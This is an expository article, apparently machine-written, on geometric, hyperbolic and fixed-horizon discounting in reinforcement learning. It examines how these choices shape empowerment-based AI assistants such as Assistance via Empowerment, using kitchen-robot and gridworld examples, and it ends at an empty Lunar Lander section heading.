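# Choosing the planning horizon of an assistant's objective: geometric discounting and how far ahead a human's influence counts

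## What a planning horizon is and how a human's influence is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a numerical signal as large as possible over time. Developers use this method to train AI assistants such as chatbots, coding tools and household robots. The signal may measure the human's success at a task or, in newer work, how much the human's own choices affect what happens next. An action's effects arrive at different times, so the training objective needs a rule for how much the later ones count. The planning horizon is how far into the future that rule gives effects appreciable weight.

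The usual rule is geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight of a consequence by a fixed discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. This keeps sums over an unlimited future finite and the arithmetic simple. It also determines which human choices an assistant has reason to protect.

### The discounted sum of rewards

Suppose a kitchen robot helps one person cook, and each step lasts one minute. The state is a full description of the kitchen at that step, including where the person and the robot stand, what is in the pots, and which burners are free. An action is what the robot or the person does in that minute, such as passing a knife or lifting a tray. A policy is the rule, which may involve chance, that either of them uses to pick an action in a given state. The reward is a number that the robot receives at each step, in this case 1 for every minute that dinner is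 ready and 0 otherwise.

Adding up all future rewards fails in general because, as Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, points out, the sum diverges. With a geometric discount the robot maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₖ is the reward k minutes from now. If dinner is ready from minute 20 onwards, this comes to γ²⁰/(1−γ), or about 82 for γ = 0.99 and about 1.2 for γ = 0.9.

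These totals are hard to interpret until they are rescaled. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so multiplying each by 1−γ turns them into a probability distribution over delays. If K is a random delay that equals k with probability (1−γ)γᵏ, then the expected reward K steps ahead is (1−γ) times the expected discounted sum, because both are averages of the rewards with these weights. For example, suppose a timer rings in any given minute with probability 1−γ, and when it rings, somebody looks at the kitchen and notes the reward. For γ = 0.99, the rescaled value of the dinner is 0.82, which is the probability that the timer does not ring in the first twenty minutes.

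*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) gives a short proof of a more general version that covers the whole spread of possible returns as well as their average. The same weights, applied to states, give the discounted share of time a system spends in each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates this share for a machine that wears and needs replacing. In the long run, the machine is in good condition 66.7% of the time. If it starts in good condition, the discounted share is 69.0%, because discounting gives more weight to earlier times.

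Papers differ on whether K starts at zero or one. If it starts at zero, as in the sum above and in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), the present moment counts and the mean delay is γ/(1−γ). If it starts at one, the first moment that counts is the next step, K equals k with probability (1−γ)γᵏ⁻¹, and the mean delay is 1/(1−γ). The two means differ by one step, which matters little when the horizon is hundreds of steps but can matter a good deal when it is short, especially when measuring influence. A present action cannot change the present state, so any weight on delay zero falls on a state the action can't influence. With γ = 0.5, that is half the weight. From here on, K starts at one.

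### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The geometric distribution has no cut-off, so we summarize its reach with a figure such as the mean horizon, 1/(1−γ). The median, the delay within which half the weight lies, is shorter because a long tail of large delays pulls the mean up. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a more flexible figure, the ε-effective horizon, which is the smallest number of steps beyond which at most a share ε of the weight remains. Under a geometric discount, the share beyond step k is γᵏ, so the ε-effective horizon is log ε / log γ, rounded up, and setting ε to one half gives the median.

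| Discount factor γ | Mean horizon (steps) | Median (steps) | 1% effective horizon (steps) | Weight beyond step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 90% |

Leike also proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and the discounted sum rescaled as above, ignoring everything after the ε-effective horizon changes the value of any policy by at most ε. For example, a robot with γ = 0.9 per minute could ignore everything beyond 44 minutes and misjudge the value of any plan by at most 0.01.

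Discount factors that look nearly alike can give very different horizons. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by less than one per cent but makes the mean horizon ten times longer. The horizon also depends on the length of a step. If engineers rebuilt the kitchen robot to act every second and kept γ = 0.99, its mean horizon would shrink from 100 minutes to 100 seconds. Keeping the 100-minute horizon would take a γ of about 0.9998. We can therefore learn little about foresight from a discount factor unless we compare it with the natural timescale, the time a task takes to finish or a choice takes to have its effect.

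### Influence in bits

Rewarding a robot for having dinner ready assumes that someone has told it, or that it has worked out, that the person wants dinner. Influence-based objectives don't require knowing what the person wants, because they measure how much the person's actions determine what happens later.

The measure is mutual information. Start with entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty: for outcomes with probabilities p it is the sum of −p log₂ p, in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between an action A and a later state S is the entropy of S minus the entropy that remains once A is known:

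I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Suppose the person sets a pan on the left or the right burner, each with probability one half, and the pan stays there. Learning the choice removes an observer's one bit of uncertainty about where the pan will be, so the person's influence is one bit. If the robot always slides the pan to the left burner, the later position carries no information about the choice, and the person's influence is zero. If the robot leaves the pan alone half the time and otherwise puts it on a burner at random, the pan ends up where the person wanted it three times in four, but the person's influence is only 0.19 bits. Influence is high only when outcomes vary and actions account for the variation. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) interprets the quantity similarly.

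Empowerment is the most information that a person's possible actions can carry about later states. In the original form, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, one considers sequences of H actions from the current state s and takes the maximum over all probability distributions on those sequences:

empowerment(s) = max I(A₀, …, A_H₋₁ ; S_H | s)

When nothing happens by chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. With two free burners, the pan's position contributes one bit. If the robot lifts a tray off two more burners, the pan can go on any of four, and its position contributes two bits.

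*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) raises two objections to the definition. First, the number of steps H is arbitrary and doesn't depend on the agent's own discount rate. Second, a measure based on a single later state can miss control over the path to that state. The paper constructs pairs of states with equal empowerment for every H, although one state in each pair allows more control over the path that follows. A geometric look-ahead partly addresses the first objection by tying the measure to a discount factor, but somebody still has to choose that factor, and the look-ahead does not address the second objection.

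Effective empowerment measures influence in the same way, but it uses the actions the person actually tends to take instead of taking a maximum. Someone who uses the left burner nine times in ten has 0.47 bits of influence through that choice, and someone who always uses it has none, however many burners are free. In Ji and colleagues' example, a hiker at a summit with trails running down every side has high empowerment, which they call potential empowerment. The hiker's effective empowerment is high when different intentions lead the hiker down different trails. Ji and colleagues measure the influence of skills, which are whole patterns of behaviour that respond to circumstances, while *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures the influence of the person's current action.

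*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* argues for the effective version on practical grounds, because an assistant sees only what the person does and has no samples from the more capable behaviour that the person might adopt. The drawback is that the measure then depends on the person's habits. Clearing a burner that the person never uses adds nothing to effective empowerment, even if the only reason they never use it is that a tray has always covered it.

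### Two places where time enters

An assistant that maximizes influence over a stretch of time needs two decisions about time. One is how late an effect of a present choice may appear and still count. The look-ahead discount, λ below, settles this: it is how fast the weight of a present choice's later effects falls with delay. The other is how much the person's influence at later moments counts when the assistant adds influence up. The return discount, γ from here on, settles that. Written out, the assistant maximizes the expected value of

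I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …

where Iₜ is the mutual information between the person's action at step t and the state K steps after it, and K is a geometric delay with factor λ.

Suppose a person decides in the morning whether to soak beans for the evening, and either choice is equally likely. After thirty minutes, the robot needs the bowl and could empty it without leaving a trace. While the bowl stands, the state of the kitchen reveals the person's choice, which counts as one bit of influence. Emptying the bowl destroys the part of that bit that falls after minute 30, which is a fraction λ³⁰ of it. This loss grows with λ. With λ = 0.9 it is 0.04 bits, and almost any other gain in influence outweighs it. With λ = 0.99 it is 0.74 bits, and with λ = 0.999 it is 0.97 bits.

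Raising λ lengthens the look-ahead and shifts protection from brief choices to lasting ones. A choice whose effects disappear on their own after ten minutes, such as which chopping board to use, is worth 1−λ¹⁰ bits. That is 0.65 bits with λ = 0.9, 0.10 with λ = 0.99 and 0.01 with λ = 0.999.

The measured influence also depends heavily on what the assistant counts as the state. If the state includes everything that affects what happens next, the information that a single action carries about the kitchen k minutes later can only stay the same or shrink as k grows. The beans count from the first minute because the robot can see the bowl. If the robot looks only at what is in the stew pot, the morning's choice doesn't register until about 600 minutes later. Assuming the stew then stays in the pot, the choice is worth λ⁶⁰⁰ bits, which is about 0.002 with λ = 0.99 and 0.55 with λ = 0.999. The familiar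 worry that a short horizon misses delayed effects applies most directly to measures like this one, which track only part of the state.

For rewards, looking at a random moment is equivalent to averaging over all moments, but this is not true for mutual information, because an observer who does not know how much time has passed may be unable to infer the choice from the state. Suppose the person chooses which of two pots to stir first and then alternates every minute. Anyone who knows the time can recover the choice from the pot in use, which gives a full bit of information at every delay. At a random moment with λ = 0.99, the pot in use gives almost no information about the choice. The information at a random moment is never more than the weighted average over moments, and it can be far less. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) instead computes empowerment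 separately for each number of steps up to a limit and adds up the results with a discount λ.

The look-ahead changes which situations rank as empowering, even in very small worlds. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment for every square of a grid divided in two by a wall with a door. With a look-ahead discount of 0.5, which gives a mean delay of one step (counting from zero), the highest values include the middle of each half. With 0.95, a mean delay of nineteen steps, the highest values are around the door, where different commitments lead quickly to different regions.

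The return discount, γ, governs a different trade-off, between the person's influence now and later. Suppose the person has one bit of influence a minute on a cluttered worktop. Clearing it would take the robot ten minutes, during which the person could influence nothing, and would raise their influence to two bits a minute from then on. Leaving the clutter is worth 1/(1−γ) and clearing it is worth 2γ¹⁰/(1−γ), so clearing wins once γ exceeds about 0.933. A robot with γ = 0.99 therefore clears the worktop, while one with γ = 0.9, or a myopic one with γ = 0, leaves it as it is. This choice doesn't depend on λ, since the bits might concern only where the pan is one minute later.

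The two discounts also enter the computation at different points. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that, for a fixed look-ahead of n steps, the empowerment of each state can be computed without information from neighbouring states. In contrast, value iteration, a standard method for computing discounted returns, passes values between neighbouring states. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* also says that its λ resembles the γ of reinforcement learning but serves a distinct purpose. The mathematics does not require the two to be equal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* nevertheless uses a single γ in both places, so lengthening the look-ahead also makes the assistant give more weight to the person's later influence.

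## Why the geometric discount is the usual choice

The geometric discount used in influence-based assistants comes from reinforcement learning, where it became the default mostly for practical reasons. It keeps totals finite, lets them be calculated with a short recursion, makes future states easy to sample, and gives an agent no reason to change its plan merely because time has passed. None of these advantages determines how large the discount factor should be, and some don't apply to objectives that measure influence.

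### Finite totals, recursion and sampling

Rules other than the geometric discount also keep totals finite. An engineer can count every step equally up to a fixed last step. Leike also lists a power discount, which gives the reward at step t a weight of t^−β, with β above 1. With β = 2, about half of the remaining weight at step t falls within the next t steps, so the agent looks further ahead as t grows.

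The stronger reason is computational. Let V(s) be the expected discounted total from state s under some policy. Then

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where r is the reward now and s′ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation. With γ = 0.99, a dinner that will be ready in 20 minutes is worth 81.8 and one that will be ready in 19 minutes is worth 82.6, and the first number is 0.99 times the second. A robot can therefore learn from one minute's experience by moving its estimate for the present state towards r plus γ times its estimate for the next. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use some form of this method, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, point out. It works because each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. If the weight at delay t were 1/(1+t), the first step would halve it and the second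 would multiply it by two thirds, so no single multiplier would turn the next state's total into the present one.

Sampling is easy for a similar reason. A simulator can draw a state at a random geometric delay by running forward and stopping with probability 1−γ after each step. It need not record how long it has run, because the remaining wait has the same distribution at every step. A trainer with a recording of past behaviour could draw delays from any other distribution just as easily. The particular benefit of the geometric distribution is that the sampled state obeys a recursion. With probability 1−γ it is the next state, and otherwise it is a new draw made in the same way, starting from the next state.

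### Plans that hold as time passes

A discount is time-consistent if an agent that reconsiders its plan later, having learned nothing unexpected, still chooses to follow it. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which discounts have this property when an outcome's weight depends only on its delay. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 uses the ratio of the weight at a one-year delay to the weight at a two-year delay. In 1957, the same person uses the ratio of the weight at no delay to the weight at a one-year delay. The two decisions agree in general only if these ratios are equal, and only weights of the form γᵗ, where t is the delay, meet this condition for every pair of dates.

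This result doesn't cover weights that depend on the calendar. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is near, its weight changes as it approaches, but if it matters because it is a birthday, the weight stays the same. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, proved the general condition for time consistency, which is that an agent may adopt new weights at every step as long as the weights of the remaining dates keep the same proportions to one another. Any fixed schedule of weights by date meets this condition. Equal weights up to a fixed last step also meet it, but the designer has to know the last step in advance.

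An agent whose planning window moves along with it can postpone a reward forever. In an example adapted from Lattimore and Hutter, the robot can serve a stew once, for a reward of 1/2 in the first minute, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third and so on. A robot that counts only the present minute and the next always finds a better reward one minute away, so it keeps planning to serve in the next minute and never does. A robot with γ = 0.9 compares discounted rewards of 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58 for the first four minutes, and serves in the third as planned. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes failures like this endless waiting to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

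How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter say that serious inconsistency seems rare there, presumably because few games have rewards like the stew's. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in a geometric discount, cause only small losses. There may be a further problem if an agent foresees its own change of mind. Strotz notes that it then has a reason to remove its later options in advance, and in a shared kitchen some of those options may also be the person's.

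For an assistant that maximizes influence, a geometric return discount does not guarantee consistent plans over time. In Strotz's argument, the value of what happens on a given date is settled by that date, but the influence of a choice depends on what happens afterwards. In the morning, the robot has a reason to leave the soaking beans alone, because emptying the bowl would cut short the effect of the choice the person has just made. If it reconsiders thirty minutes later and counts only the influence of choices made from then on, it no longer counts the morning's choice and loses that reason. To protect the beans, the robot must either stick to its morning plan or keep counting earlier choices whose effects are still unfolding.

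Even where consistency holds, it is not a reason to care less about later events. Strotz remarks that he has given no reason why anyone should discount at a constant rate. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) says that economists chose the rule because it was tractable, and that Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were.

### What axioms of rational choice allow

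In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) derived a form of discounting from seven axioms about preferences among prospects and lotteries over them. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there.

1. **Asymmetry:** an agent that prefers p to q does not also prefer q to p.
2. **Negative transitivity:** an agent that does not prefer p to q, or q to r, does not prefer p to r.
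3. **Independence:** mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
4. **Continuity:** if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
5. **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions:** two policies that produce the same process from a state are equally good there.
6. **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks its future policies in the same way just before and just after an action.
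7. **Horizon continuity:** following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the value of never switching as n grows.

The first four are standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they give each prospect a utility U. Now fix a state s and an action a. By the sixth axiom, the utility of taking a and then following a policy Π ranks all policies in the same order as the expected utility of following Π from the next state. Two expected-utility scales that always agree can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier, so

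U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The constant R acts as the reward and the multiplier Γ as the discount factor. The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action. It can even exceed 1 for some of them, as long as later contributions shrink in the long run, which the seventh axiom requires.

Pitis gives an example that no constant γ fits. A walker follows one of three parallel paths along a cliff forever and may jump down a level but never climb. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. If the modeller sets γ = 0.9 and chooses rewards that fit the best available routes, staying high gets a value of −30 and staying in the middle −20, which reverses their order. For any γ, some reward function gives the best policy the right value, so a constant discount can be good enough for finding that policy. But it may misrank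 other policies, and a trained assistant may well end up with one of them. A variable Γ could respond to events, for example by staying near 1 while beans soak and falling when the person leaves the kitchen for good.

### Three meanings of a discount factor

A discount factor can stand for the chance that the interaction continues at each step. Fedus and colleagues show that discounting by γ gives every policy the same value as not discounting in a world that ends with probability 1−γ at each step. Under this interpretation, γ is an empirical estimate. If a household keeps its robot for two years on average, the right value per minute is about 0.999999, while 0.99 would imply an average of only 100 minutes. An engineer who ends simulated runs at a realistic rate and also discounts counts the same risk twice.

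If the discount represents the chance that things end at each step, it could justify giving less weight to a person's later influence, because influence that never comes about needs no protection. But the relevant chance is that the person's choices stop having effects. The chance that a chat session ends is a poor substitute, because the person goes on living after the assistant has left, and a choice it spoiled today may still matter to them then.

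The factor can also express a preference for earlier results over later ones that are equally certain, which economists call pure time preference. The ethical objection is that timing alone is no reason to count a result less. Pigou compared this kind of discounting to a defect in a telescope, and Jevons, whom Strotz quotes, wrote that "people of good sense will not discount the future except for uncertainty". With γ = 0.99 per minute, a choice the person will make in three hours counts for 16% as much as the same choice made now, and one they will make tomorrow counts for almost nothing. It is hard to see what about the person could justify these differences.

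The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave a reply that Pitis uses to motivate the axiom of horizon continuity. Without impatience, anything that happens in a finite period can become negligible beside the endless future that follows, so some discounting is necessary for finite outcomes to matter. This is a fair point about endless futures, but it only requires weights to fade eventually, and it doesn't support any particular rate. It also has little force for one person's influence, because a human life is finite and so is its undiscounted total. A better defence would be that the person wants early results. An assistant could then discount at that person's rate, for the outcomes they are impatient about.

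The third use of γ is to aid learning. Rewards far in the future depend on many chance events, so an agent needs more data to estimate their total, and a lower γ shrinks their contribution. This may help an engineer train a better assistant, but it is no reason to consider a person's later influence less important.

### Lower discounts as a training aid

Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used algorithm, on three tasks of up to 2,000 steps: visiting fifteen zones as fast as possible, visiting fifteen zones that each had a time limit, and turning six zones the same colour. The goal was a high undiscounted score, and they trained the robots at γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. Lower discount factors improved the final undiscounted scores on all three tasks, even though a reward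 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004% of its weight at γ = 0.99.

They traced the difficulty to variance. Without discounting, the total reward from the same starting point varied far more between runs as the horizon grew, which made PPO's value estimates unstable. They then modified PPO to predict both the average and the spread of the total reward, and to update more cautiously where the spread was large. Without a discount, this version scored 16.2 on the task with time limits, against 14.2 for ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99, and came within one per cent of ordinary PPO's scores on the other two tasks.

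The discount had drawbacks that the training gains partly hid. In one difficult layout, where two zones were about to expire, the robots trained with γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most of them soon failed. The choice of γ also affects which system scores best. A two-level controller that picked the next zone and then steered towards it scored 22.0 on the timed task, compared with 14.2 for ordinary PPO. When Li and colleagues scored the same systems with γ = 0.99, ordinary PPO came out ahead, 1.12 to 0.91, so a developer who evaluated with the training discount would have kept the system that did worse on the timed task.

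### Hyperbolic discounting and several horizons at once

A constant, known risk of ending leads to a geometric discount, but the risk may be unknown. Write h for the hazard rate, so that the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−ht) and γ = e^(−h). Fedus and colleagues, following earlier work by Sozou, suppose that h has an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the geometric discounts over all possible hazards gives

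∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−h/k) · e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

The hyperbolic discount at delay t is 1/(1 + kt). For k = 1, it equals the average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1. It drops quickly at first because γᵗ shrinks quickly when γ is low, and more slowly later, when only the high values of γ still contribute much to the average.

Experiments have found that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward t days away by 1 + kt. This kind of discounting can reverse preferences. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the day arrives. Suppose k = 0.2 per day. From 30 days away, the $100 is worth 100/7 = 14.3 and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so the person prefers to wait. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the person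 takes the $100. The preference changes five days before the first payment, when both are worth 50. A geometric discounter prefers the $110 at every distance if its daily discount factor γ is above 0.909, and the $100 at every distance if γ is below that.

This reversal comes from applying the original curve each day without updating it, not from uncertainty about risk alone. An agent that has survived for 30 days has evidence that the hazard is low. If it updates on that evidence, its k falls from 0.2 to 0.2/(1 + 0.2 × 30), or about 0.029. The later payment is then worth about 107, and the agent keeps to its original plan.

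| Rule | Weight at delay t | Total weight | Does the plan hold later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γᵗ | 1/(1−γ) | Yes |
| Moving window of H steps | 1 up to delay H−1, then 0 | H | Not in general |
| Fixed last step | 1 until that step, then 0 | Number of steps left | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, same curve at every step | 1/(1+kt) | Infinite | Not in general |

Hyperbolic discounting is a mixture of geometric discounts, so an agent can approximate it by learning several geometrically discounted values, each with its own Bellman equation, and taking a weighted average. Fedus and colleagues tested this where an agent had to choose between paths of different lengths under an unknown hazard. When the assumed distribution of hazards was correct, the mixture predicted the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best single γ they tried, though one well-chosen γ still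 picked the right path.

In one study, an agent that used hyperbolic discounting beat a strong baseline on 14 of 19 Atari games. An agent that learned the same set of horizons but acted on a single geometric discount did about as well, so the gain apparently came from learning several horizons rather than from acting on a hyperbolic discount.

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent adjust the mixture. In one of their examples, a longer horizon does not simply make the agent more patient. The agent can take 10 now, or receive 0, then 50, then −50. The second option is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72, so as γ rises from 0 to 1, the agent switches to the second option and then back to the first. In small grid worlds, the best mean horizon was 16 to 32 steps for collecting scattered items and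 128 steps for seeking a short-lived jackpot and then smaller rewards.

Their agent learns a separate value for each discount factor, and a small network sets the weight of each value in each state. Over three tasks in sequence, worth about 40 points each, the agent's return stayed between 36 and 40. In the third task it always found the 36-point jackpot but collected the remaining 4 points less reliably, and in five of the ten runs the network gave more weight to discount factors that were not the best for that task. The experiments used lookup tables rather than large neural networks, and the experimenters reset the exploration and learning rates whenever the task changed.

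The network learned its weights by reducing errors in predicting the undiscounted total for an episode. The method therefore finds useful horizons for a score and an episode length that someone has already chosen. It could help train an assistant to maximize a person's influence over a month, but someone would still have to choose that period.

### What a copied discount factor brings with it

Developers often start from a discount factor that worked before, but the time it covers depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, which is 100 seconds if each step lasts a second and 100 days if each lasts a day. The γ of 0.9 in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a horizon of ten steps, whatever their length. Pitis compares this dependence on step length to interest, where an annual rate is larger than the monthly rate that produces the same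 growth.

An engineer who halves the step length must replace γ with its square root to keep the discount per minute unchanged, because two half-steps must together multiply the weight by γ. In general, a step n times as long needs γⁿ. The table starts from a robot that uses γ = 0.99 with one-minute steps.

| Length of a step | Mean horizon if γ stays at 0.99 | γ that preserves the original discount per minute |
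|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 0.99983 |
| 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 0.99499 |
| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 0.99 |
| 1 hour | about 4 days | 0.55 |
| 1 day | 100 days | 0.0000005 |

The conversion assumes that all steps last equally long. In a conversation, a step might be a word fragment or a whole reply, and the next reply might come after ten seconds or after a week. Discounting by the step treats both gaps as equal. The developer should discount by elapsed time if γ is meant to reflect a risk that accumulates over time, but counting turns may be more accurate if γ is meant to reflect how many further decisions a person makes.

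## A fixed number of steps: Assistance via Empowerment

A designer can set an assistant's look-ahead without a discount by fixing a number of steps, T, and measuring the person's influence only at step T. Empowerment in its original 2005 form works this way, with the person choosing all T actions before seeing the result of any. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of an open grid where a walker can, at each step, move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put. In T steps the walker can reach 2T² + 2T + 1 cells, which is 5 cells (2.3 bits) for one step and 61 cells (5.9 bits) for five.

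Because only the state at step T counts, walking to the window and back by step T scores the same as never moving, and an effect that arrives at step T + 1 adds nothing. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv mention that one could measure information about the whole sequence of states, but they use only the last state for simplicity.

### A corridor with two possible improvements

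Suppose a person stands at one end of a corridor five cells long. An assistant can either clear a three-cell alcove that runs off beside the person or open a door at the far end to a 4-by-4 room, entered at one corner. The person can stay put or move one cell per step. The table shows how many cells they could occupy at step T in each case.

| T | Alcove cleared | Door opened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 cells (2.81 bits) | 4 cells (2.00 bits) |
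| 6 | 8 cells (3.00 bits) | 8 cells (3.00 bits) |
| 7 | 8 cells (3.00 bits) | 11 cells (3.46 bits) |
| 20 | 8 cells (3.00 bits) | 21 cells (4.39 bits) |

With T = 3 the assistant clears the alcove, because the person cannot reach the door within three steps and opening it would not increase their empowerment. With T = 20 it opens the door. Only T differs between the two cases, so the designer's choice of T decides which improvement the person gets. T = 3 is a good choice if the person wants somewhere to put down a bag, but T = 20 is better if they want somewhere to spend the afternoon.

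But a long T hides differences in how quickly the person can get to places. With T = 20, a shortcut that cut the walk to the room from five steps to one would be worth nothing, since the person can reach all 21 cells either way. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a 100-cell maze. It ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits over one step and from 4.50 to 6.41 bits over ten. If T were long enough to cross the maze from anywhere, every cell, whether a central junction or a dead end, would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

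Some later researchers have tried to avoid relying on a single T. *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, develops a "soft-horizon" version of empowerment for game-playing programs. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* uses a discounted sum over several horizons, which serves the same purpose, but the designer still has to choose a discount.

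### From a measure to an assistant

Klyubin and colleagues had in mind an agent that seeks empowerment for itself. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a human's empowerment instead, and called the method Assistance via Empowerment. The assistant's reward at each step is

R = R_original + c · E(human's state)

where R_original covers anything the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, E is the person's estimated T-step empowerment, and the weight c sets how much empowerment matters. The assistant maximizes the sum of these rewards, discounted by γ.

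Computing E exactly takes too long when a person is waiting for the assistant to react, so Du and colleagues also used a faster substitute. The program starts from the current state, simulates T random actions, records the final state, and repeats this N times. The bonus is the variance of the final states, on the idea that a person with more options will end up in more varied places.

Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Two equally likely positions ten cells apart have a variance of 25, while ten equally likely adjacent cells have a variance of only 8.25, even though the person has one bit of choice in the first case and 3.3 bits in the second. Variance also counts scatter that the person does not control. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *AvE* (2020), one referee asked what a wheelchair trained on this bonus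 would do at a road, since jaywalking can end in many ways and using the pedestrian crossing almost always ends on the other side. Du and colleagues acknowledge that substituting variance for empowerment assumes chance affects all states weakly and about equally.

Random actions also shorten the look-ahead. Someone who takes 100 steps in random directions on an open grid typically ends up about ten cells from the start, although walking straight would take them 100 cells away. A simulation with T = 100 will therefore rarely reach a room 50 cells away, and the assistant may account only for options much closer than T steps.

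### What T and the return discount each do

Here T replaces the look-ahead discount, and the return discount γ works as before. A high γ can partly make up for a short T, but only if the assistant expects the person to move closer to what it could improve.

In the corridor, suppose that T = 3 and that the assistant can make only one of the two improvements, which takes effect at once. If the assistant expects the person to stay where they are, clearing the alcove is better at every step, and therefore for any γ. Now suppose that it expects the person to walk to the far end and stop there. Once they arrive, they can reach 10 cells within three steps if the door is open, but only 4 if it is closed. Clearing the alcove is still better for the first two steps, so the assistant does that if γ is below about 0.68 and opens the door if γ is higher.

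The reward in this method depends only on the current state, since the simulations start there and use random actions. A geometric return discount therefore gives plans that stay consistent over time, as it does with any other reward that depends only on the state. This is not generally the case when the assistant measures the influence of the person's actual choices. However, the simulations leave out what the trained assistant will do next, so an assistant that opens a door and is about to close it again still receives the full bonus for the open door.

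Du and colleagues give no value for T or γ in either experiment, so it is hard to tell how far ahead their assistants looked.

### The gridworld experiment

The first experiment compared the method with goal inference, in which an assistant keeps a list of possible goals and updates the probability of each as it watches the person move. A simulated person headed straight for a goal on a small grid, but heavy blocks stood in the way. The assistant could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it could slide a block to any free neighbouring cell. Two blocks trapped the person in a corner in one scenario, and four blocks surrounded them in the centre in the other. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

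To estimate empowerment here, they sampled 1,000 random trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. They also tested the variance substitute and an assistant that knew the goal. The table gives the percentage of successful trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps to the goal in those trials.

| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
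| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance substitute | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference worked better when the list of candidate goals was short and included the right one. When the list was wrong or very long, the goal-inference assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the person's goal. The person then stopped in the next cell and waited, so the assistant learned nothing more and left the block there. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would normally move such a block, because it restricts the person's movement whatever their goal is.

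People took more steps with the empowerment assistant than with the best version of goal inference. They averaged 5.24 steps compared with 4.35 in the corner, and 4.8 compared with 2.57 in the centre. Most of the difference probably arises because the assistant doesn't know the goal. It is rewarded equally for freeing the person on any side, so it will often start with the wrong one. The horizon may also have contributed. If T is long enough for the person to walk around the blocks, opening one exit puts almost every free cell within reach, and the assistant gains little by opening a second exit closer to the goal. It would gain more from the second exit if T were shorter.

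The test was easy for an empowerment objective, since more freedom of movement nearly always helps someone cross a grid. Another referee pointed out that the role of reinforcement learning in this experiment was unclear, which makes it even harder to tell what the return discount contributed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later reported that the method did worse than an assistant acting at random on harder versions of the task.

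### The Lunar Lander experiment

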